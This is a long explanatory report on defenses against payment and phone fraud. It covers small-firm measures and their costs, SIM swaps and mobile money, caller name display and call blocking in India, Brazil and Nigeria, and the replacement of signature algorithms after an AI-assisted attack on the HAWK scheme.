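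Official complaints are a weak basis for this measure because many victims never report a scam. A Gallup survey cited by Rupy estimates that American consumers lost about $68 billion in 2025, or roughly $250 per adult. Losses reported to the FBI come to less than $80 per adult, even though they include business losses. Surveys can also be wrong, since a few very large losses can swing the total, but asking the same questions every year would at least show the trend.

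A phone company could measure the effect of a label by copying the Chrome experiment. It would show the label to one random group of customers and not to another, then compare what the two groups lost to scams of every kind over the following year. If one customer in 1,000 falls for a scam each year, the company would need about a million people in each group to detect a 15% drop in victims. That is too many to interview, so the company would have to work with banks, whose fraud claims also cover scams that started with a text or a social media message.

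## Setting this up in a small firm

Small firms get the same fake invoices as large ones, but they rarely have anyone who knows how to configure defenses against them. The builder who buys from Halden Timber, for example, has an office manager and a bookkeeper, who can spare perhaps an hour on a Friday afternoon for the setup.

### What small firms have now

The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses in late 2025. Among firms with one to nine employees, 43% required some form of two-factor login, up from 35% a year earlier, compared with 90% of firms with 250 or more. These figures include texted codes as well as passkeys, so the share of firms that could withstand a relay attack is lower.

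The other measures show a similar gap. The first three rows of the table come from the British survey and the last from Statistics Netherlands' *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient*.

| Share of firms that have | Under 10 staff | 10–49 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 68% |
| A written cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 89% |
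| Security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 84% |
| At least ten of twelve listed precautions | 13% | 38% | 86% |

Part of the gap is reasonable. In the Dutch data, outside attacks caused an incident at 16% of the largest firms in 2024 and about 3% of the smallest, and a firm with five laptops doesn't need every precaution a bank needs. But a fifth of small Dutch firms do nothing to stay safe online, according to Alert Online (2025), a survey for a national awareness campaign.

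Small firms also lag in protecting their email domains. Security Management's *Bedrijven passen steeds beter internetstandaarden toe* reports that large Dutch firms score much better than small ones on the email checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC. EasyDMARC found the same pattern in the United States, where Fortune 500 companies are well ahead of the fast-growing private firms on the Inc. 5000 list in moving from DMARC monitoring to enforcement.

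Official surveys don't seem to ask whether a firm calls a supplier back before changing the supplier's bank details. The closest British question is whether staff have an agreed process for dealing with fraudulent emails. They do in 58% of all firms and 94% of large ones. *Economic Crime Survey 2024* (Shah, Cleary and colleagues), a separate Home Office survey of 3,477 employers, found that 47% of construction firms had none of the listed anti-fraud measures, compared with 36% of all firms.

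### What gets in the way

Hardly any small firm has its own IT staff. In the smallest British firms, only 3% of the people responsible for cyber security had an IT job. One owner asked relatives for advice because "all the grandkids are sort of into it", but found their answers too technical. Many firms hire help instead. Among those with 10 to 49 staff, 64% pay an outside security provider, a larger share than among the biggest firms. The provider supplies the missing skills but also gives criminals another way in, because it often holds an administrator login for each client. A criminal who fools the provider's help desk can reach the firm's mail without contacting any of the firm's staff.

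Small firms also rent their mail and phone systems, so they can change only the settings the provider offers. The builder can't sign calls, and if a small phone company's old equipment strips the signatures, the builder's only remedy is to switch companies. Email is difficult because the mail host, the invoicing service and the newsletter tool all send mail in the firm's name. Each needs its own setup, and none of those companies has a full list of the senders.

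Many of the builder's customers are homeowners with free email accounts. DMARC can confirm that a message came from the mail company, but not that the homeowner opened the account. If a customer emails asking for a refund to a new bank account, the office manager should call the number on the signed contract. A firm that uses a free address can't publish a DMARC policy, since it doesn't own the domain. Moving twelve people to the firm's own domain costs around $7 each per month, or about $1,000 a year.

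Verified names and logos cost money and take paperwork. A certificate for showing a logo beside email often costs more than $1,000 a year, and the kind needed for Gmail's blue check mark requires a registered trademark. Palisade found that 87.3% of domains with email authentication strict enough to show a logo haven't published one, so even firms that have set up strict authentication seem to see little value in a logo, or haven't heard of the option.

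The last obstacle is a well-founded fear of blocking the firm's own mail. An SPF list can point to other companies' lists, but a receiving server will make at most ten lookups to read them all. Suppose the builder's mail host needs four lookups, the newsletter tool three and the invoicing service three, which uses all ten. If the builder then adds a scheduling tool at the end of the list, the server stops before it reaches that entry, and the tool's mail fails SPF. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) counted 148,655 domains over the limit, 4.8% of those with an SPF list. Such a message can still pass DMARC through DKIM, but only if somebody has set DKIM up.

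### A firm of twelve people

Suppose the builder's firm has twelve staff, all with company email, and forty suppliers. The owner, office manager and bookkeeper handle payments. The prices below are approximate US prices, and the hours are estimates. The supplier-change rule comes first because it protects the largest sums.

#### The supplier-change rule

The office manager looks up each supplier's phone number in a contract or old invoice and stores it with the account number. This takes a little over three hours at five minutes per supplier. Writing and explaining a one-page rule brings the total to about five hours. After that, nobody changes an account without calling the stored number, and a second person approves the change. Six changes a year at 20 minutes each would take another two hours.

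In a firm this small, one of the three people will often be on vacation, so the rule should say that the payment waits or the third person steps in. The owner must not be able to waive this rule. The firm should also check that its business bank account allows two approvers, since some basic accounts don't.

The rule stops fake invoices that redirect a real supplier's payment, even when they come from that supplier's hijacked mailbox. Each quarter, the owner can check whether people follow it by looking for a note of the call for each of the last five changed accounts. A stored phone number edited shortly before the bank account is a bad sign.

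#### Passkeys for mail and banking

Email comes first because anyone who controls a mailbox can reset the passwords of most other accounts. The three people who handle payments get two hardware keys each, one of them a spare, which costs about $180 in total at roughly $30 per key. The other nine can use the passkeys built into their phones at no charge. The work takes about six hours, based on 20 minutes per person and two hours for the administrator settings.

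If the bank doesn't accept passkeys for business accounts, the firm should use the strongest method the bank offers, usually its own app. Among British firms that suffered fraud after a cyber attack, 40% blamed hacking or attempted hacking of an online bank account.

This step stops callers who relay passwords and codes. The most common mistake is to leave the old login methods on. The office manager can check for this by trying to log in from an unfamiliar computer with a password and a texted code.

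#### Recovery contacts

The firm then lists the accounts it can't work without: mail administration, the domain name, the bank, the phone company and the accounting software. Each needs two people who can restore access, and the firm keeps printed recovery codes in a safe. This takes about three hours and costs nothing if the firm already has a safe.

Small firms often forget to check who controls their domain name. If a web designer registered it under a personal account, that designer, or anyone who hijacks the account, can redirect all the firm's mail. The firm should move the domain to an account in its own name. It should also arrange for its IT provider to reset logins only after calling the owner or the office manager on a number already on file.

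These measures stop lockouts and impersonators who go through another company's help desk. One warning sign is a recovery address that belongs to a former employee. Once a year, the second person on the list should try to log in while the first is away.

#### Enforcing the email domain

The bookkeeper can use the company card statement to find most of the services that send mail for the firm. Setting each of them up to sign with the firm's domain, and publishing a monitoring-only DMARC record, takes about three hours. Reading the resulting reports takes half an hour a week for two months, and tightening the policy takes another hour. Some companies summarize the reports for free, but $20 a month is a reasonable budget.

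Even after a month each of monitoring and quarantine, the reports won't include services that send email only once a year, such as a payroll service that sends tax forms in January. It helps to ask the accountant about these before telling email providers to reject messages that fail authentication.

Enforcement stops outsiders from using the firm's exact address, but not a lookalike. If the setup contains a mistake, customers will say that an invoice never arrived, and the reports will show one of the firm's own services failing. The office manager can set the policy back to monitoring at once, but some mail providers will keep applying the stricter policy until their stored copy expires, often within an hour or a day.

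#### Optional extras

An email logo would cost more than the four steps above combined, counting at least $350 for an American trademark application, an annual certificate and perhaps ten hours of paperwork. Branded calling usually involves vetting and a fee for each call. Neither prevents much fraud against a builder whose customers already know the firm. Buying two or three of the most obvious lookalike domains takes half an hour and costs about $15 a year each, but criminals can still register other spellings.

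### Whether it pays

| Step | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-change rule | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Passkeys | 6 hours, $180 | 2 hours, $30 |
| Recovery contacts | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Domain enforcement | 8 hours, $240 | 4 hours, $240 |
| Total, with time at $40 an hour | $1,380 | $630 |

Over five years, the rule costs about $120 a year and the whole package about $780. A firm breaks even when its yearly chance of a fraud, multiplied by the loss and by the share of frauds prevented, equals the yearly cost.

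Among British firms with fewer than 50 staff that had faced fraud, the median total cost over a year was £100 and the mean was £1,960, according to Shah and colleagues. The case for spending money therefore rests on rare, large losses. Enterprise Nation's *Home Office warns small firms are being hit by fraud* gives 83 reported invoice frauds in September 2025, averaging more than £47,000, or about $60,000. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these a callback rule prevents, so the figure of 70% used here is a guess. At that rate, the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a fraud is at least 0.29%, or about one in 350. The whole package pays for itself if the chance is at least 1.9%.

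At September's pace, Britain would see about 1,000 reported cases a year among 1.4 million employers, a chance of about 0.07% for each employer. But only 32% of the firms that Shah and colleagues surveyed had reported their latest fraud to anyone outside the firm, and 22% of those went to the police or another law enforcement agency, which is about 7% of victims. If victims of invoice fraud report at the same rate, the true chance is about 1%. It is probably well below that, because someone who has lost $60,000 is more likely to call the police than someone who threw away a fake bill.

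For an average employer, then, the rule roughly breaks even. Many employers, such as cafés and hair salons, rarely pay a large invoice, so a builder who pays several a month is more likely to recover the cost. A firm that couldn't survive a $60,000 loss also has reason to spend more than the averages justify, as it does on fire insurance.

The other steps cost more than they save by preventing invoice fraud alone. Passkeys also protect against break-ins unrelated to payments, which this estimate leaves out. Domain enforcement mostly protects people outside the firm. If a homeowner sends a $15,000 deposit to a criminal who emailed from the builder's address, the homeowner may bear the loss, so the builder has less reason to spend eight hours preventing it.

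### Protection that comes switched on

When the person who could prevent a loss isn't the one who suffers it, it makes sense not to leave the decision to that person. A mail company could sign each customer's messages with the customer's own domain from the first day, publish a monitoring record and read the reports. It could also turn off texted codes once everyone in a customer's firm has a passkey.

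Leaving small firms to set this up themselves hasn't worked well. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280.3 million active domains that found DMARC records on only 15.9 million, nine years after the first version of the standard. Dutch website scans suggest that firms do better when the protection comes with something they buy. In CBS's *Toepassing van internetstandaarden voor websites van bedrijven* (2026), small firms' websites met modern standards at least as well as those of medium-sized firms. CBS suggests that small firms more often hire specialists, who apply newer standards when they build the site.

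The main objection is that such defaults would strengthen a few large platforms. A firm that gets its mail, logins and passkeys from one company can lose all of them at once if that company suspends its account by mistake. If the largest providers treat their own customers' settings as normal, mail from everyone else may look more suspicious, including mail from firms that run their own servers. Berezin, writing for the Internet Society, looked at the top million domains and found 36,455 mail server names that matched no known provider. Many belong to regional hosting companies and small firms, whose mail is most likely to get lost.

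That worry applies much more to filtering than to authentication. Anyone can publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records without paying a platform, so requiring mail to pass those checks treats a two-person web host and Google alike. The harm to small senders comes from the private scores that providers give unfamiliar servers, and a provider can turn on protection for its own customers without scoring other senders more harshly.

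A more practical problem with automatic enforcement is that a mail company can't tell whether an unfamiliar sender in the reports is a criminal or the builder's new scheduling tool. The default should therefore stop at monitoring. The mail company can then send the owner a short list of senders and ask which ones belong to the firm, which would take a few minutes to answer instead of most of a working day. The owner should also be able to switch off the defaults and move the domain to another company. Small senders whose mail is refused should get a specific reason and have someone to appeal to.

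## Covering people with basic phones, shared phones or no papers

Each of the builder's twelve staff has their own smartphone and has official papers to prove who they are. Most of the tools described so far are designed for people who have both. In poorer countries, hundreds of millions of people have no smartphone or data connection, share a phone with relatives, or have no official papers.

### Who the tools leave out

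In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women and 595 million men don't use the internet on a phone (GSMA, *810 million women still not using mobile internet*, 2026). That is about three in ten adults, since 74% of men and 65% of women do use it (TelecomLead, *GSMA Report*).

Women in these countries are also 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, a difference of about 210 million people, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026). Together, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of men and two-thirds of women own one. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports a smaller gap of 7% for owning any phone.

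There seems to be no current global figure for shared phones, because the main surveys count owners and users. Pakistan gives some idea of the scale. Business Recorder reports that the country's gender gap in phone ownership was still 27% in the latest survey, while the gap in mobile internet use had fallen to 8%. A likely explanation is that many women go online on a relative's phone.

Recent World Bank estimates put the number of people without official proof of identity at 800 to 850 million, mostly in Africa and South Asia. About half are children.

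| Condition | What it rules out | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Basic phone, or a smartphone without data | Confirmation in a bank's app, passkeys on the phone, encrypted messaging, caller logos | Calls, texts, dialed menus, calling back, blocking by the phone company |
| Shared phone | Any check that treats the phone as one person, including texted codes and often passkeys | Separate SIM cards and PINs, if each person can keep theirs private |
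| No official papers | A SIM or payment account in the person's own name, identity wallets, online identity checks | A relative's SIM, cash, an agent who knows the person |

A hardware security key solves the problem of shared computers at work, but most basic phones can't use one, and at $30 it costs more than many of those phones.

### What people use instead

Even the cheapest phone has a SIM card with a secret key that the phone company also knows. The SIM uses this key to answer a fresh challenge when the phone joins the network. This proves the SIM's identity only to the phone company, so a bank has to rely on the company to confirm it. 2G networks don't prove their identity to the phone, so an SMS blaster can pose as a real mast.

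Mobile money relies on the same key. It is an account held with a phone company, and in much of Africa it does the work of a bank account. A payment goes roughly like this:

1. The customer dials a code such as *123#, and a text menu opens. The format, called USSD, needs no data connection.
2. The phone company recognizes the SIM, so the customer doesn't type a username.
3. The customer chooses "send money" and enters the recipient's number and the amount.
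4. The customer enters a PIN.
5. Some services, including Kenya's M-Pesa, show the recipient's registered name and give the customer a few seconds to cancel.

The last step does the same job as the payee-name checks that British and European banks introduced, and it works on a phone with a two-line screen.

Agents, usually shopkeepers, exchange cash for mobile money and sign up new customers. They also help people who can't read the phone menu, some of whom tell the agent their PIN. People without papers often depend on a relative or an agent to hold money for them.

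Banks that serve these customers mostly text them a code to confirm a login or payment. For everything else, people rely on the caller's voice, so cheap voice cloning affects them at least as much as smartphone owners. Scammers can also use translation software to produce speech in languages they don't know. A family code word is one defense that works equally well on any phone.

### Stealing a phone number

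Because the number stands in for the person, criminals try to take it over. In a SIM swap, they persuade or bribe someone at the phone company to move a victim's number to a new card:

1. The criminal collects the victim's name, identity number and perhaps PIN, often by calling and claiming to work for the phone company.
2. The criminal tells a shop or agent that the SIM is lost and asks for a replacement.
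3. The agent activates the new card, and the victim's own phone loses its signal.
4. The criminal receives the victim's calls and texted codes, resets the PIN and sends the money away.

The lost signal is the main warning sign. In a village where the network often fails, the victim may not suspect anything until the next day.

The security company Kaspersky reported in 2019 that a single gang in Brazil had swapped the SIMs of 5,000 people. Mozambique's largest bank was seeing about 17 cases a month, and one businessman in the country lost $50,000. SIM swaps don't always require dishonest staff. In 2020, Princeton researchers tried to take over 50 of their own prepaid numbers at five American phone companies and succeeded 39 times, mostly by answering weak security questions.

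Mozambique's phone companies responded by giving banks a way to check whether a number had recently moved to a new SIM. If it had done so in the past two or three days, most banks blocked the payment. Kaspersky reported that fraud then fell sharply. The check works on any phone because the customer doesn't have to do anything.

A total block is hard on people who keep all their money on the phone, however. Suppose a mobile-money company replaces 100,000 SIMs a month, 100 of them for thieves who each take $80. A two-day block would save $8,000, but if it cost each of the 99,900 honest customers just 10 cents in inconvenience, the harm would total about $10,000. A spending limit of $10 a day for two days would save $6,000. If only one honest customer in ten needed to spend more than that, the harm would be about $1,000.

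### Impersonation on mobile money

One common mobile-money scam doesn't require a stolen phone number. The scammer sends a text that looks like the company's usual notice of an incoming payment, then calls and says the money went to the wrong person. The victim "returns" it out of their own balance. Checking the recipient's name doesn't help, because the victim expects to see a stranger's name. The victim could expose the trick by dialing the menu and checking their balance, but the caller usually presses them to act quickly.

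In phone surveys that the research group CGAP published in 2017, more than half of mobile users in Ghana and about a quarter in Tanzania said they had received scam texts. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of scams in general, in which 83% of adults in Kenya, 77% in South Africa and 73% in Nigeria had encountered at least one. Voice calls played a part in 51% of the scams.

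They also cite an industry estimate of about $300 million in losses linked to telecom fraud in South Africa, and describe it as close to 1% of the country's GDP. This can't be right, since South Africa's GDP is around $400 billion, so the losses would be less than 0.1%.

### India: registered names and blocked calls

India now shows the name of an unknown caller on the screen, using phone companies' own customer records. The system is called Calling Name Presentation, or CNAP. TRAI's *Recommendations on Introduction of Calling Name Presentation (CNAP) Service* (2025), from the telecoms regulator, describes how it works. Suppose Meera, a tailor, gets a call from a man named Ravi:

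1. Each phone company keeps a database of its customers' names and numbers.
2. Meera's company looks up which company currently serves the number that is calling.
3. It asks that company for the name, or checks its own database if Ravi is also its customer.
4. Meera's phone shows Ravi's registered name beside the number.

The name doesn't travel with the call, so an old link along the route can't remove it, as old links do with call signatures in the United States. But the calls aren't signed, and the lookup uses whatever number the call displays. If a fraudster spoofs a bank's number, Meera's phone will show the bank's name, which makes the fraud more convincing. TRAI recommends that the caller's phone company send the name with the call once India has retired its older networks.

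The government first aimed to finish the rollout by March 31, 2026, according to Rediff's *CNAP Pilot Begins*. The service launched nationwide on November 1, and many phone companies had already switched it on, according to the Indian broadcaster Manorama News (2026). It covers only 4G and newer networks for now, so people with the oldest phones still see only a number. Kumar (2026) reports in *DoT directs telecom operators to roll out caller name display service* that the government will consider 2G, 3G and fixed lines separately.

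The phone must also support the feature. TRAI wanted every new device sold in India to have it from a suitable date, such as six months after the government's notice. In 2025 the telecoms department agreed but still had to raise the matter with the electronics ministry.

Many of the complaints concern whose name to show. According to Outlook Business' *Whose Name Should Show Up on Caller ID?*, phone companies asked the government whether to show the name of the buyer, the user, the company or the brand. Businesses can now apply to display a preferred name, but they need a trademark or another qualifying registration. Kanchwala (2026), in *No More ‘Unknown Number’ Calls?*, points out that a SIM registered in a relative's name or with a fake ID will display the name it was registered under. For example, a woman whose SIM is registered to her husband will appear under his name.

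The Free Press Journal editorial *Government Mandates Mobile IDs In a CNAP* (2026) called for safeguards against spoofing and a reliable way to complain. The service is five weeks old, and no measured results seem to be available. It is probably most useful for exposing a mismatch, such as when a caller claims to be from a bank but the screen shows a private person's name.

#### Foreign calls that show Indian numbers

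India's other system blocks spoofed calls that name display can't detect. When a call arrives from abroad showing an Indian mobile number, the gateway checks whether that customer is roaming. If the customer isn't, the gateway blocks the call. Phone companies began by checking their own customers' numbers, which caught about a third of the spoofed calls. To catch the rest, they had to share roaming data, because one company can't tell whether another's customer is abroad. The central system went live in October 2024. Commsrisk's *India’s Communications Minister Heralds Success of Sharing Roaming Data* (2024) puts the government's funding for it at 387 million rupees, or $4.6 million.

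In one early 24-hour period, the system blocked 13.5 million calls, about 90% of the foreign calls identified as spoofed, according to Telangana Today. India's Ministry of Communications (2026) says the system has cut spoofed calls showing Indian numbers by nearly 99%.

A fall of that size is plausible, since scammers have little reason to keep making calls that never arrive. But the 99% figure covers only foreign calls that show Indian mobile numbers, so it leaves out calls from scammers who switched to SIM boxes inside India, foreign numbers or internet calling.

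The same ministry scores phone numbers by fraud risk and shares the scores with banks, which can delay or refuse a payment. Banks say this has prevented potential fraud worth more than 14 billion rupees (about $155 million) since May 2025. That total presumably includes some genuine payments.

#### Numbers reserved for banks

Indian regulators are also moving banks, brokers and other financial firms to phone numbers that begin with 1600. CDSL's *Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) Direction* (2026), a notice from a securities depository to its member firms, describes the change as mandatory and phased. The prefix is part of the number, so even a 2G phone shows it.

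Chile went further in August 2025, according to Altwlkany and colleagues, by requiring all commercial calls to use the prefix 600 if the customer has a relationship with the caller and 809 if not. As with other marks, a missing prefix is only weak evidence of fraud until nearly every honest firm uses the right one. The network still has to stop callers from faking the prefixes.

### Brazil: signed calls and a dispute over blocking

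Brazil uses the American call-signing standard, STIR/SHAKEN, in a program called Origem Verificada ("verified origin"). The industry body ABR Telecom manages its central platform. A company that wants its name to appear on the screen when it calls registers through one portal, whichever carrier it uses, according to a guide from Vivo, one of the country's largest phone companies.

According to Vivo's guide, the calling company must have an internet-based voice service, and the person answering must have an iPhone X or later or a fairly recent Android phone. Someone with a basic phone sees no mark.

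The program has an October 2028 deadline, according to *Verified Origin* by SipPulse, a company that sells phone network software. The government went further in a provisional measure published on October 13, 2026. Grupo AMANHÃ's *Telefonia terá novas regras contra fraudes* (2026) reports that phone companies must authenticate the calls on their networks and may block those that fail. The measure also creates a national database of who holds each number. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, has 60 days, until about December 12, to write the detailed rules. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately but lapses if Congress doesn't approve it.

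Blocking could help people with basic phones because they wouldn't need to see a mark. But if Anatel counts calls that arrive without a signature as failures, honest customers of small phone companies with old equipment could have their calls blocked.

At least four Brazilian phone companies, including TIM and Algar, challenged Vivo's spam filter before Anatel, the country's telecom regulator (Bucco, 2026, *Vivo Anti-Spam leva operadoras à Anatel e abre disputa sobre bloqueio*). Vivo said the filter targets mass and fraudulent calls and doesn't affect companies that follow the rules. Three months later, Anatel issued six orders against TIM, Algar and two others over calls with falsified numbers (Bertonzin, 2026, *Anatel manda TIM e Algar bloquearem chamadas com número adulterado*). The orders make Vivo's concern about those networks more credible, though they don't prove that it blocked the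 right calls.

The main published result comes from the call-center industry's association, which says that companies using the verified mark had up to 70% more calls answered, TeleSíntese reports. That is the best case, and it doesn't measure fraud. Guimarães (2026), in *Ligação autenticada também pode ser golpe*, warns that an authenticated call can still be a scam.

### Nigeria: an identity behind every SIM

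Nigeria's program ties each SIM to a National Identity Number, an 11-digit number in a government database that also holds the person's fingerprints and photo. The phone company sends the customer's identity number to the database and compares the result with its own records. This should let investigators find the owner of a line used for fraud, but it doesn't show anything to the person receiving the call.

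The government ordered the linking in December 2020. In April 2022 it barred about 73 million unlinked lines from making calls, when fewer than 100 million of the country's more than 200 million people had an identity number. The regulator set a final deadline of September 14, 2024, and shortly before that date said 153 million SIMs, or 96%, were linked.

Those figures measure compliance, and there seems to be no public estimate of how much fraud the program has prevented. A SIM in an innocent person's name can still pass. Mondaq's *TMT Nuggets Q2 2026* reports that the telecoms regulator and the central bank have since been working together more closely against fraud. This could let banks act on information from phone companies, as banks in India do.

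The database has also leaked. In June 2024 the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative reported that a website was selling Nigerians' identity details for 100 naira each, about seven US cents. A criminal preparing a SIM swap needs this kind of information.

### Are robocalls mainly an American problem?

Most research on robocalls uses American data, so it offers little evidence about whether other countries need the same defenses. To compare the United States with other countries, Altwlkany and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, monitored about 12,000 unused American phone numbers and 102,000 elsewhere between June 2025 and February 2026. Calls to unused numbers are probably unsolicited. Of the 8.7 million calls they logged from callers who rang at least twice, 95.1% went to the American numbers. American numbers received an average of 693 calls each, compared with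 about four elsewhere, a ratio of 163 to 1.

The true ratio may be much lower. The calls reached 240,163 different American numbers, but only about 12,000 were available on a typical day. Either the researchers replaced their numbers very often, or the count of available numbers is too low. Dividing the calls by all 240,163 numbers gives about 35 per number, roughly eight times the rate elsewhere. Numbers that changed hands quickly may also have received calls meant for previous owners.

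The study had other limits:

- The system was off from July to mid-September and for ten days in November.
- When it answered calls with a warning about recording, call volume sometimes fell tenfold, so callers seem to avoid numbers that behave oddly.
- The researchers grouped all other countries together. Britain alone received half of the calls outside the United States, so the average says little about Kenya or India.

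Among the calls that software could classify, 59.7% of those outside the United States concerned financial services, often threats over loans, compared with 29.7% of those in the United States. Common scripts in Hindi included a claim that a loan was overdue and a threat of legal action or a visit.

Robocalls seem to be concentrated in the United States, but phone fraud isn't. Altwlkany and colleagues cite about $900 million in Japanese losses to phone fraud in 2025, or roughly $7 per resident. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion, or about $3 per resident. The two countries count differently, but the comparison suggests that a live caller working on one victim can do more damage than millions of recordings. Software that looks for high call volume can easily miss such a caller, so few robocalls in a poorer country don't necessarily mean little fraud.

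### The dispute over compulsory registration

More than 150 governments require people to identify themselves to get a SIM. The main argument is that fraudsters can't hide behind anonymous numbers. Registration also protects the owner of a number, because a phone company that doesn't know who its customers are can't tell a customer who has lost a SIM from a thief. India's caller name display also depends on registration.

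India has the strongest evidence that registration gives the authorities information they can act on. By February 2026, phone companies had cut off more than 8.8 million connections that software flagged as suspicious and whose owners failed a second identity check, according to the Ministry of Communications. They also disconnected nearly 4 million lines after about 793,000 reports from the public, about five per report. The ministry doesn't say how many of the disconnected lines belonged to honest people who had moved, couldn't reach a shop or never saw the request to verify their identity.

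Critics make three separate objections.

#### Exclusion

Rights groups estimated in 2021 that between 23% and 33% of Ugandan adults had no national identity card. Without one, a person there can't legally register a SIM or open a mobile-money account in their own name. Nigeria CommunicationsWeek reports that a biometric identity rollout across Africa, costing about $1 billion, has raised concerns about exclusion and privacy.

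#### Surveillance

A SIM register that helps the police find a fraudster also helps a government find whoever called a journalist. The risk depends largely on who can search the register and whether they need a court's permission. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government could not require people to link their phone numbers to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. But the state still searches phone records in other ways. For example, the software behind the 8.8 million disconnections can compare the photos on SIM applications to find one face under several names. This helps catch SIM sellers who register hundreds of cards, but it also involves searching the faces of most of the adult population.

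#### Weak results

Mexico scrapped its first SIM register in 2012 after the register's data appeared for sale and phone extortion had risen, though it has since brought registration back. In the Philippines, which made registration compulsory in late 2022, investigators told the Senate the next year that they had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey. Scam texts there fell in 2025, but scam calls rose 78% in the third quarter, according to a broadcaster's report cited by Altwlkany and colleagues. Registration may have helped reduce scam texts, or scammers may have switched to calling.

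Whether SIM registration is worthwhile depends mostly on how easily criminals can get a SIM in someone else's name. If a gang can buy registered cards from poor people for a few dollars each, the rule barely hinders it, while people without papers lose phone service. Checking shops that sell unusually large numbers of SIMs would probably do more than demanding another document from every customer.

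Governments can also keep the benefits without cutting people off. A person without papers could get a line that receives calls, reaches emergency services and handles small payments if a registered relative or local official vouches for them. The phone company could limit how many strangers the line can call each day, which would make it nearly useless to a scam center but still useful to an ordinary person.

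### Designs that work on any phone

The most reliable designs for basic phones leave the work to the network or the bank.

| Design | Where it runs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers | India, Italy, Britain | Large falls in spoofed calls, but no measure of money saved |
| Checking for a recent SIM change before a payment | Mozambique | Reported sharp fall in SIM-swap fraud |
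| Showing the payee's registered name in the menu | Kenya | Years of daily use, but apparently no published trial |
| Reserved prefixes for banks or commercial calls | India, Chile | No published effect on fraud |
| A short number that connects callers to their own bank | Britain | In use since 2021, but no measured effect on fraud |

Italian phone companies have rejected an average of 7.5 million foreign calls a day showing Italian numbers since November 2025, Altwlkany and colleagues report.

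In Britain, a person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and dial 159, and the network connects them to their bank. Three digits are easier to remember than a helpline number. A poorer country could copy this cheaply, but the call has to be free. Many people keep no credit on their phones and would otherwise leave a missed call and wait for someone to ring back, so they would again be answering a call they can't verify.

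The dialed menu could also show whether a call really came from the bank, as Monzo's status screen does. A customer would hang up, dial the bank's usual code and read "We are not calling you" or "We called you at 10:42". Customers wouldn't need an app, a data connection or a name on the screen. Nobody seems to have tested this, but banks would only need to connect their call records to a menu they already run.

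Trusted agents can help people who can't read a menu by checking a balance or calling the company for them. Agents need supervision, since one who knows a customer's PIN can empty the account. Customers can provide some of it. In a field experiment in Ghana, Francis Annan found that agents overcharged far less often after customers learned the official fees. A similar campaign could teach customers that no agent or phone company employee ever needs their PIN, though the experiment tested overcharging, not impersonation.

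## Replacing signature algorithms that weaken

Signed calls, passkeys and certificates are secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the algorithms that depend on this. The American government and several large companies are now hurrying to replace those algorithms.

Halden Timber's toy signatures used RSA, but most newer tools use elliptic-curve signatures. In these, the private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by taking that many steps through the points of a curve. A computer can calculate the point quickly without taking every step, but the fastest published method for recovering the number from the point takes about 2¹²⁸ operations at the usual key length of 256 bits. The most widely used curve of that length is P-256.

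### What each tool signs with

| Tool | Usual algorithm | What a forger could do after working out the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Signed calls | P-256 | Give any number an A, in the name of any phone company |
| Passkeys | Mostly P-256, some RSA | Log in as the user |
| Email (DKIM) | Mostly RSA | Send mail that passes DMARC for someone else's domain |
| Website certificates | RSA, P-256 or P-384 (a longer curve) | Pose as any website to people whose connection the forger controls |
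| Content Credentials, EU wallets | Mostly P-256 | Sign a fake video as a broadcaster, or create identity documents |
| WhatsApp and Signal | Curve25519, another 256-bit curve | Pose as a contact without a change of key, given access to the account or server |
| SIM cards, authenticator codes | A shared secret instead of a key pair | Nothing, because there is no public key to start from |

The damage also depends on who can see the public key. Phone companies publish theirs so that other companies can check calls, so a forger could target any of them. A website keeps its users' passkey public keys in its own database, which the forger would have to steal first. Such a theft is nearly harmless today, but if private keys could be computed from public ones, anyone with a stolen database could log in as its users.

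The keys of certificate authorities would be the most useful to a forger, because a single key can sign a certificate for any website. Certificate transparency might not expose the false certificates, because most public logs sign their proofs of logging with P-256, and a forger who could break P-256 could fake those proofs too.

Basic phones would lose the least. Mobile money relies on the secret inside the SIM, and a weakness in elliptic curves doesn't affect that.

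### When a break starts to matter

A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so encryption needs replacing long before anyone can break it. Live authentication doesn't have this problem, because each challenge is used only once. Someone who works out the key of Halden's bookkeeper in 2031 can't use it to log in with a challenge the login server sent in 2026.

Once a signature algorithm is broken, a forger can log in, sign calls and issue certificates, and every check will pass. A company that switched to keys for a stronger algorithm the day before would lose nothing, but no company will know the date in advance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, still gives priority to replacing encryption but thinks replacing signatures has also become urgent.

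Signed documents are an exception because people rely on them for years. Once the signature algorithm is broken, a forger could write a contract, date it last May and sign it with Halden's old key. A trusted timestamp made before the break would protect the genuine contract, provided the timestamp service used an algorithm that is still secure.

### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, though nobody has built one. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review for possible adoption by NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working with an operator who was not an expert in this kind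 of cryptography.

HAWK hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The model found an unexpected symmetry in the grid that shortens the search for the key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At 20 million steps a second, that cuts the time from about 29,000 years to less than four hours. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK.

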